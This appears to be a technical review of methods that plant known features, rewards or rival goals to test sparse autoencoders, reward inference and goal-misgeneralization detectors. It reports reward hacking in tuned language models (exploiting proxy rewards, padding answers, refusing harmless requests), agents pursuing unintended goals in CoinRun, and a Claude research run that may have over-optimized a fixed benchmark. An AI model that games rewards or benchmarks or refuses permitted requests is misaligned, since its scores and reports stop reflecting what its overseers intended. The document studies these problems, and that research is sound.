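Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active per data point. They tested four types of SAE and gave each the correct settings, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

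TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other three failed because of how they learn. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on how many directions can be active for each input allows fewer alternative solutions. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, an SAE can apparently approximate most activations using 20 directions that are largely unrelated to the planted ones.

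In a more realistic version, the most common feature appeared in about one data point in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% to 73% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Missing a rare feature barely affects the average error, so training does little to make an SAE learn it. No SAE came close to full recovery here, which makes it harder to tell whether the methods or the data caused the failure.

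### Random baselines on real models

Korznikov and colleagues then checked whether the usual tests on language models would detect such failures. They trained SAEs on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them with versions in which some parts were held at or near their random starting values. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and a frozen encoder keeps its random weights. The directions of a soft-frozen decoder can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

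The table gives results for BatchTopK on one layer of Gemma. Probing measures how well a single latent identifies a property of the text, such as its language. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
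| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In another test, one language model described what activates a latent, and another used the description to predict when the latent would be active. The predictions scored 0.88 for the soft-frozen autoencoder and 0.90 for the fully trained one.

No single baseline matched the trained SAEs on every test, so Korznikov and colleagues go somewhat too far when they summarize the results by saying that the baselines match trained SAEs. Across the layers and models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature. But when the experimenters raised the minimum cosine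 with the starting point to 0.95, which limits the cosine with a true feature to about 0.31, probing fell only to 0.64 and editing to 0.68. An SAE can therefore score fairly well on these tests without learning the right directions.

Frozen versions of TopK also scored close to the fully trained one on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK succeeded with planted features only because the set-up was simple. This doesn't follow. The tests on Gemma barely distinguish learned directions from random ones, so similar scores are weak evidence about whether TopK found Gemma's features.

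### Adding correlation and hierarchy

Features in language probably don't occur independently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 planted features in 768 dimensions, about 34 of them active at a time. To make features occur together, they draw correlated, normally distributed numbers gᵢ for each data point and activate feature i when gᵢ exceeds a threshold, which they set so that the feature is active with a chosen probability pᵢ. They also arrange 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and at most one child of the same parent can be active at once, as with "dog" and "bird" under "animal".

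They gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. The results reproduced several patterns that researchers had seen in language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents but poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor latents.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well.
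- With more active latents, SAEs missed fewer occurrences of a feature but raised more false alarms.
- Classifiers trained directly on the activations detected features better than any SAE did. Their F1 score, which combines missed features and false alarms, averaged 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the best SAE.

These similarities are some evidence that the artificial activations resemble real ones, although a quite different generator might produce the same patterns.

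The benchmark also helped explain the results for Matching Pursuit. This type of autoencoder finds the direction that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, the planted directions overlapped more. The other types then explained less of the variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, even as its MCC and F1 fell. Apparently it could use chance overlaps between directions to reduce error without finding the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more flexible encoders overfit easily, which may be why simple ones are hard to beat.

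Flexibility isn't always harmful, though. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a search for the best latents for each input, and recovered nearly all the planted features in 16 settings. But their method also penalizes similar directions that are active together, and their planted features occurred independently, so the method might do worse on hierarchical features.

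SAEs can also be tuned too closely to a fixed benchmark. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude worked overnight to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench. Claude raised the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.95 and, within another day and with occasional human input, reached the classifiers' 0.97. In a comment, the author suspected that much of the gain came from over-optimizing for this particular artificial dataset, and planned to build varied versions to check.

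### Testing the tests

Planted features can also show whether the standard tests for SAEs on language models reward the right thing. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, made artificial versions of three tests from SAEBench, the most widely used collection. One was sparse probing, which uses a few latents to classify data points. The others work as follows:

- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data where two properties always coincide, such as being a doctor and being male. It then deletes the latents most associated with the irrelevant property and measures how much of the bias disappears.
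- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) deletes the latents that matter most for recognizing one class, and checks whether this hurts recognition of that class more than of others.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on SynthSAEBench and measured the correlation between their rankings on each test and their rankings by MCC. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

| Test | Latents used or deleted | Rank correlation with MCC |
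|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | +0.87 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 |

Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the planted directions and their exact amounts. On SCR with ten latents deleted, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, possibly because a perfect SAE needs only one or two latents for the irrelevant property, so deleting the rest removes useful information.

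Sparse probing did best, but it distinguishes poorly between good SAEs. Nearly all of them scored above 0.99 on single features, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On a real Gemma SAE, Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions so that each latent had the wrong one. The probing score barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, because probing uses only the latents. A high probing score is therefore no evidence that the decoder's directions are right.

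These verdicts depend partly on the artificial data. When Chanin changed how often features occurred or how much their amounts varied, the correlation for SCR with ten deletions ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, though each version had only five trained SAEs. Two other SAEBench tests can't be checked this way because they need features that mean something in natural language.

### What if real features are different?

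All these generators assume that an activation is a sum of a few fixed directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) observes that much of the theory about when features can be recovered also assumes a particular way of generating the data. Some features may not fit the fixed-direction assumption. For example, the small networks trained on modular addition place numbers around a circle, which no single direction can represent. If language models contain many such features, an SAE could recover every planted direction in a benchmark and still describe a language model badly.

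Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this limit, call their benchmark a lower-bound test, and rely on the same inference from failure as Yang and Kim. But the artificial features may be harder to find than real ones. Random directions can overlap badly, whereas a trained network might reduce the overlap between features that often occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that SynthSAEBench has about as much overlap as a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

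The details of the generator matter a great deal, even among generators that add up sparse directions. Choi and colleagues planted different numbers of equally common features in 768 dimensions and measured the mean cosine after one-to-one matching.

| Planted features | ReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

In Choi and colleagues' experiment, ReLU did at least as well as TopK throughout. But when Tang and colleagues planted 1,000 features in the same number of dimensions, TopK recovered 85% of them and ReLU recovered none. Tang and colleagues scored the encoder's directions and required a cosine above 0.95, while Choi and colleagues scored the decoder's, which may account for some of the difference. Still, a researcher who ran only one of these experiments could choose the wrong type of SAE for a model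 that resembles the other.

Choi and colleagues say it is unclear which of their settings best reflects real activations. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tries to match real activations more closely by planting directions from an SAE already trained on a Gemma model. This makes the angles between features more realistic only if that SAE found the right directions. The features also still occur independently of one another.

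Without knowing the true features, researchers can still check whether repeated training runs learn the same directions. In Choi and colleagues' artificial data, this consistency had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true features. Checking consistency would not expose an error that every run makes, such as merging "dog" with "animal" because merging them lowers the penalty. Researchers can also plant a rule or a hidden behaviour in a language model and test whether an SAE helps someone find it, which avoids assuming how the model stores its features.

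## Planting a reward function and trying to recover it

The most direct way to plant a goal is to write a reward function and train an agent on it. The experimenter then gives a reward-inference method only the agent's behaviour and compares the inferred reward with the original.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell with introducing it in 2000, and show that economists independently developed similar mathematics for inferring people's preferences from their choices. In both fields, an agent in state s takes an action a, moves to a next state s′ and receives a reward R(s,a,s′). Its return is the sum of its rewards, with each later reward multiplied by another factor of γ, a number below 1, for every step. A policy gives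 the probability of each action in each state.

Inferring a reward requires an assumption about how the agent turns reward into behaviour. The simplest is that it always acts optimally. The maximum-entropy version assumes that it maximizes its return plus a bonus for randomness, so that it usually takes better actions but sometimes takes worse ones:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′)),

Q(s,a) = E[ R(s,a,s′) + (γ/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s′,a′)) ].

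Q is the value of an action, including what follows from it, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. The method searches for the reward function R that makes the observed actions most probable. Suppose an agent repeatedly faces the same one-step choice between left and right, and goes left 88% of the time. Then β times the difference between the two rewards is log(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

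### Many rewards, one behaviour

Behaviour alone can't identify the exact reward. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This change is called potential-based shaping. Suppose an agent moves from A to B to G, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for entering G, where the episode ends. Set Φ(B) = 0.5, and Φ = 0 for A and G. Moving from A to B now earns 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and moving from B to G earns 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The return from A is 0.9 both before shaping (0.9 × 1) and after it (0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5), because the 0.5 subtracted on leaving B, discounted to 0.45, cancels the 0.45 added for reaching it. From any state s, shaping lowers the return of every plan by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best plan stays the same.

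Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much ambiguity about the reward remains even with unlimited data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. An agent that always acts optimally reveals which actions are best but not by how much, so very many reward functions fit its behaviour. A maximum-entropy agent with a known β reveals more, because it makes a mistake less often when the mistake loses more reward. If β is unknown, halving every reward and doubling β gives the same behaviour.

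Two kinds of ambiguity remain even when β is known: shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. Suppose a gamble ends in a win or a loss with equal probability, and the true reward is 10 for a win and −10 for a loss. A recovered reward with the signs reversed also averages 0, so it explains the agent's behaviour equally well. If the chance of winning then rises to 90%, the gamble is worth 8 under the true reward and −8 under the recovered one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the effects of actions change, one can choose any average values for those actions and find a reward function that produces them and still fits all the old behaviour. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state, as they do in the gamble.

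This ambiguity is harmless if the aim is only good behaviour in the same environment, because the same actions are best under every remaining candidate. It matters a great deal for the claim that a model has the intended goal, because that claim concerns new environments. Watching the agent in several environments can rule out some candidates.

### Measuring the distance to the planted reward

Comparing rewards number by number would count shaping as an error, so researchers standardize both rewards first. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance called EPIC, which removes shaping and then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen sample of moves. The distance is √((1−ρ)/2), so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the exact opposite. A small distance limits regret, the return lost by optimizing the recovered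 reward instead of the true one, if the sample covers the moves the resulting agents make.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC's limit depends on the size of the reward's numbers, and not on the gap between the best and worst policies. Their own family of distances, STARC, also removes the second ambiguity, the moving of reward between outcomes. One version replaces each reward with

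E[ R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) − V(s) ],

where V is the average return from a state when the agent acts at random. It then divides by the overall size, so that scale doesn't matter. To see it work, give the agent at B a second option, an exit that ends the episode and pays nothing, with Φ = 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Both after standardizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
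| B to G | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B to exit | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

STARC distances give both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, so worst-case regret is low if and only if the distance is small. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random worlds, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

Absolute STARC distances need careful interpretation. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) scales the distance from 0, for two rewards that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for two that rank them in opposite ways. It places unrelated rewards near 0.5, but 0.7 seems more accurate, since two perpendicular vectors of length 1 are √2 apart, and half of that is 0.71. Estimating the distance from samples adds further error. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated the distance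 between a reward and its shaped version as 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, when the true distance was 0. The estimates still ranked four rewards in the expected order.

### When distance and regret disagree

Instead of measuring the distance between the recovered and true rewards, one can train a new agent on the recovered reward, preferably in a changed environment, and score the agent with the true reward. Gleave and colleagues used both methods in a maze where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. The table gives EPIC distances computed over random moves. Returns closer to zero are better.

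| Reward | Distance from true reward | Return in original maze | Return with wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inverse RL, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inverse RL, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance correctly separated the good rewards from the bad ones among the four learned rewards, even when the wall was moved. The inverse reinforcement learning method trains an agent alongside the reward, and those agents did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. New agents trained from scratch on the same rewards failed, so the original agents' success in copying the behaviour was not evidence that the method had found the reward.

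Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage to mislead the distance measure. Mirage equals the true reward except near one distant spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random moves rarely reach that spot, so the measured distance is tiny, but an agent trained on Mirage finds it. When the sample also included an expert's moves, the distance rose to 0.40. The distance depends on which situations the experimenter samples, and these may not include the high-reward situations that a trained agent seeks out.

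The distance can also detect a difference that retraining misses. In a small grid, Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards that make the same route optimal. Retraining there shows no difference between them, yet their distance is 0.27. If the floor becomes slippery, one of them favours a detour away from a cliff, so retraining would reveal the difference only in that changed environment. Even when the recovered reward is right, retraining can fail because the training algorithm did badly.

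EPIC and STARC can disagree too. STARC treats the reversed gamble as identical to the original when the odds are even, because it uses the environment's probabilities. To judge a reward for a new environment, the experimenter must compute STARC with the new probabilities. EPIC doesn't depend on the environment's probabilities, but *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on moves unlike those in their training data, where the rewards may be inaccurate.

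### Gold reward models

Developers commonly tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Nobody can write down the true reward, because it is human judgement. Gleave and colleagues suggested that benchmark creators could train a reward model on a large set of human data and treat that model as the true reward.

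Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton popularized this approach in 2022. They used a "gold" reward model instead of people to label comparisons, then trained "proxy" reward models on those labels. As they optimized a language model against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Measuring this overoptimization with human judges would have required new ratings at every stage.

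A gold model is a planted solution because the experimenter can look up its score for any response. But the gold model is a neural network, so the experimenter knows what score each response gets but not why. Recovering the gold scores also doesn't show that a method could recover human preferences, which may be less consistent.

### Rebuilding a reward from a tuned model

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use known reward models to test a method that needs only responses from a tuned model and from its baseline, the model before tuning. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for departing from the baseline. If training reaches its optimum, the probability of a response y to a prompt x is

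π_tuned(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward is therefore β log(π_tuned/π_base), plus a constant that is the same for every response to that prompt. If tuning raised one response from 10% to 30% and cut another from 20% to 10%, their rewards differ by β(log 3 − log ½), or about 1.8β.

Beigi and colleagues train a network to score one response from the tuned model above four from the baseline, without computing these probabilities. Z(x) cancels out of this comparison, and the optimal scores equal the reward up to a constant for each prompt (and a scale, if β is unknown).

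Beigi and colleagues tested the method on the language model Llama-2-7B, tuned separately with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the rebuilt and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. Both rewards ranked a pair of responses in the same order in 84% to 88% of cases, and their top-scoring tenths overlapped by 89% to 93%. The researchers then trained new models from the baseline and compared them with the original tuned model, using GPT-4 as the judge.

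| Model | Score under the true reward | Win rate against the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Trained to imitate the tuned model's responses | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Trained on the rebuilt reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Trained by direct preference optimization | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Original tuned model | 4.55 | 50% |

The rebuilt reward reproduced about 94% of the improvement. Direct preference optimization did slightly better, although it trains the model on pairs of responses without building a separate reward. As in the maze, reproducing the behaviour is weak evidence of having recovered the reward. Comparing the rebuilt reward directly with the planted one gives much stronger evidence, and is possible only because the experimenters knew the planted reward.

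For any two models, the log ratio of their probabilities defines a reward under which the second is optimal, so the formula gives a reward for every tuned model, even if its training involved no reward. This reward describes how tuning changed the model's responses to the sampled prompts. Whether it also describes the training reward depends on how close training came to its optimum.

Beigi and colleagues next looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. They tested three known kinds: exploiting a proxy at the expense of a gold reward, padding answers, and refusing harmless requests. A sparse autoencoder splits the rebuilt reward into a sum of contributions from separate features. They flag a feature if it adds to the reward on known hacked responses and its average contribution there is at least two standard deviations above normal.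 They then score new responses for hacking by adding up the contributions of the flagged features.

This score separated hacked responses from others with AUCs of 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86 for the three kinds, while the proxy reward reached only 0.68 to 0.72. Simple rules, one designed for each kind, reached 0.79 for padding but at most 0.63 for the others. Retraining with a penalty on the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is better evidence than the AUCs that the features matter, because penalising them changed the model's behaviour.

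The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack, so it can't find one that nobody anticipated. Beigi and colleagues also didn't compare it with a classifier trained directly on those examples, which might do better, since such classifiers did better on artificial activations. Because the AUCs compare responses, they don't measure how often the method would report hacking in a model that hasn't learned to hack.

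### Recovering a toxicity reward

Two related projects planted a reward for avoiding toxic language. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tuned language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters and recovered rewards that classified sentences as toxic or not with 84% and 89% accuracy. These rewards were slightly more accurate than the planted one, which would be useful in a toxicity filter but means that the recovery was inexact.

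Some of the accuracy may have come from sources other than the tuned models, because the inference used 1,500 sentences that people had already labelled as toxic or not. Tuning had also barely changed the larger model, whose rate of toxic output fell only from 23.7% to 22.2%, yet its recovered reward was more accurate than the smaller model's. But when the original tuning of the smaller model went badly, accuracy fell to 50%, so the tuned model evidently supplied some of the information. Joselowitz and colleagues also found eight rewards that classified about equally well but gave quite different scores, with some mainly penalizing toxic sentences and others mainly rewarding harmless ones.

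*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) used 20,000 pairs of responses, one from the tuned model and one from its baseline, and assumed that the tuned model's response was always better. The method gives extra weight to "failures". In one version, these are pairs that the current reward estimate ranks wrongly or almost equally. Another version also uses toxicity labels to find responses that the estimate misclassifies. The table shows the results for a 410-million-parameter model with maximum-entropy inference. The distance is a form of STARC that runs from 0 to 2.

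| Version | AUC | Distance from planted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures found with labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on failures found without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version without labels classified best. Patel and colleagues describe it as the closest to the planted reward, but by their own figures it is further away than the standard method. One possible reason is that a tuned model sometimes gives the more toxic response by chance. An accurate estimate should rank that response lower, but the method counts this as an error and gives the pair extra weight, which pulls the estimate away from the planted reward. Patel and colleagues prove that their stricter constraints leave fewer candidate rewards, but this helps only if the constraints are correct.

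They also retrained a model on the recovered rewards. The model's toxic output rate fell to about 6% with their method and 9% with the standard one, compared with 4% for the planted reward. All these tests used small models and a reward with one simple theme, so they show little about recovering a reward that combines many considerations.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, study such a combination in larger models. They ask a model what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and infer how much weight the model gives to being informative, being kind and appearing to balance the two. When they tell models to be informative or kind, the inferred weights shift in the expected direction. The instruction plants the direction of the change but not its size, so the test can't show how accurate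 the weights are.

### Predicting choices after a change

Knowing an agent's reward completely may not be enough to predict its choices, because they also depend on its beliefs about the world. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume an observer who sees every decision, its circumstances and the resulting utility, scaled from 0 to 1. They also assume that the agent maximizes expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original environment. They then ask which decisions the observer can rule out after someone forces a variable to a fixed value.

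In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Only 40% of past patients had good blood pressure, but a second drug will now give it to every patient. With treatment 1, 40% of all cases had both good blood pressure and a successful outcome. With treatment 0, 20% did. The other 60% of patients had poor blood pressure, so the data don't show how well the AI expects either treatment to work for them once the drug has corrected it. It could expect success for all of them or none. Its expected success rate is therefore between 0.4 and 1.0 for treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

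Bellot and colleagues prove that, in cases like this one, an observer can rule out a decision exactly when its best case is worse than another decision's worst case. The range between a decision's worst and best cases is as wide as the share of past cases in which the variable did not already have its new value. If 90% of patients had already had good blood pressure, each range would be only 0.1 wide, and an observer could often rule out a decision from past behaviour. Behaviour therefore predicts choices best in conditions that were already common, and an experimenter who wants to test predictions about unusual conditions has to create those conditions.

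## Planting two goals that agree during training

Experimenters can create unusual conditions by planting a rival to the intended goal. They train an agent in situations where both goals earn the same reward, then place it in situations where the goals call for different behaviour. In the maze with the cheese always in one corner, for example, "reach the corner" is the rival of "reach the cheese".

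*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies in every training situation. The reward then can't show which objective the agent has learned, and the agent may pursue the wrong one outside training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) similarly classifies single levels, such as one maze layout. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the rival goal is also best for the intended goal, and distinguishing otherwise.

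Putting the rival goal into the environment doesn't guarantee that the agent adopts it. Training may produce an agent that pursues either goal or switches between them, so the experimenter has to watch the agent in levels where the two goals conflict and record which one it pursues. That record is the agent's label, and the experimenter can use a collection of labelled agents to test detectors. A detector gets an agent's internals and its behaviour in training-like levels, and has to predict which goal the agent will pursue when the two conflict. A developer has the same evidence before deployment, but no label to check the prediction against.

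The label also has to distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, since both earn little reward. Langosco and colleagues did this in a small grid by comparing whether an agent's path was better explained by heading for some square or by following a fixed policy without a goal. The probability that the agent was heading for a square was 0.9999 for an agent that went to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point changed.

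### CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. The levels varied, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization.

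The share of coins collected can mislead, because an agent running right hits many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that always moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and holes, so its score doesn't show that it partly learned to seek the coin.

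"Run to the end" is ambiguous, since the agent might be heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic, which estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have been right that the coin didn't matter, but would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

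### Adjusting the share of distinguishing levels

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed far fewer coins in testing, and more randomization reduced the misses further. Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of coin positions, and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for their agent to collect coins anywhere. An experimenter can vary either setting to produce a series of agents that pursue the intended goal to different degrees.

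A very small share of distinguishing levels may have no effect. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues only the rival goal loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing elsewhere, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. If training stops once the average return is that close to the best, it can produce this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this argument and trained agents in three grid worlds, where the share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%.

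| Environment | Intended goal | Rival goal | Share needed for standard training to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In CoinRun, 2% was enough. The share therefore doesn't reveal an agent's goal by itself, and the experimenter has to measure each agent's behaviour.

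### An intended parity and a simpler rival

The parity function described earlier allows a smaller, more exact version of the design. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) use two parities on separate coordinates of the same string. The intended parity always equals the label, while the spurious one depends on fewer coordinates and equals it with probability λ.

Suppose λ = 0.9 and an experimenter tests three networks on 1,000 strings drawn the same way as the training data. The two parities agree on 900 strings and disagree on 100.

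| Network | Correct where parities agree | Correct where they disagree | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the intended parity | 900 of 900 | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| Follows the spurious parity | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% |
| Mixes the two | 900 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 93% |

The second network has learned nothing about the intended rule, even though its overall accuracy is 90%. All three networks score the same on the strings where the parities agree, so only the strings where they disagree can distinguish the networks. Qiu and colleagues therefore test on data where the parities disagree half the time, and measure how the network's answers correlate with each parity. For the third network, the correlation would be 0.3 with the intended parity and 0.7 with the spurious one.

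Their main experiments used two-layer networks with 100 hidden neurons. When the intended parity used ten coordinates and the spurious one used four, the networks learned the spurious parity first, and its presence delayed learning of the intended one. Simpler spurious parities caused longer delays. Raising λ made little difference up to a threshold, after which the delay grew sharply. Even at λ = 0.99, the networks eventually learned the intended parity perfectly.

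Part of the delay arises because smaller errors drive training less strongly. Once a network uses the spurious parity as well as it can, it gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on agreeing strings and 0.1 on disagreeing ones. Its error is then 0.1 on 90% of strings and 0.9 on the other 10%, an average of 0.18. Without a spurious parity, an untrained network would have an average error of 0.5, so the push towards the intended parity is 0.18/0.5, or 36%, of what it would have been. When the parities agree on a fraction λ of strings, this ratio is 4λ(1−λ), which is about 4% at λ = 0.99.

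Separate groups of neurons learned the two parities. When λ was high, the neurons for the spurious parity kept their weights even after the network had learned the intended one. When λ was about 0.6, those weights faded. Qiu and colleagues checked this with a probe, retraining only the last layer to output the spurious parity. At high λ, the probe could still recover the spurious parity from networks that had learned the intended one.

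Retraining the last layer to output the intended parity improved accuracy on the disagreeing strings, especially early in training. The network therefore contained usable information about the intended parity before it used that information in its answers. A successful probe for either parity is weak evidence about which one the network follows.

### Predicting which rule will win

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested detectors in nearly the way described above. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false. In the training data, a string was true if it was properly nested, like "(())", and false if it had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, like "()))". A model could therefore classify every training string correctly by either checking the nesting or counting the brackets.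 Strings such as "())(" separate the two rules, because the numbers are equal but the nesting is wrong.

Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that track nesting, without using those strings. At the end of a string, such a head gives consistently higher or lower attention to positions where closing brackets have so far outnumbered opening ones. They predicted that any model with at least one such head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, this prediction was correct for 96% of the models with such a head, and it identified 68% of all the models that followed the rule.

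They also tried a classifier based on five simple attention statistics, and a baseline that used only the training settings: depth, number of heads and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The table gives the AUC on models held out from fitting.

| Predictor | Settings seen before | New combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nesting heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
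| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For familiar settings, the training settings alone did better than the models' internals, so looking inside the models would have seemed pointless if the experimenters had tested nothing else. For new settings, the internals were the only useful evidence. A fair test of a detector therefore needs both a baseline that ignores the internals and models trained in ways the detector's designers haven't seen.

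Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly, which reduced accuracy on training-like strings by only 0.6% on average. On the separating strings, models with one kind of nesting head then followed the nesting rule more often. These heads were good predictors of the rule even though they apparently interfered with it. Researchers who relied on this causal test, accepting a pattern only if removing it weakened the behaviour, would have rejected a useful detector.

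Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 small language models that turned statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules differ on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The detector checked for an early attention head that focused on the main clause's auxiliary, and flagged 59 models as following the main-clause rule. Of those, 76% did follow it, and they made up 85% of all the models that did.

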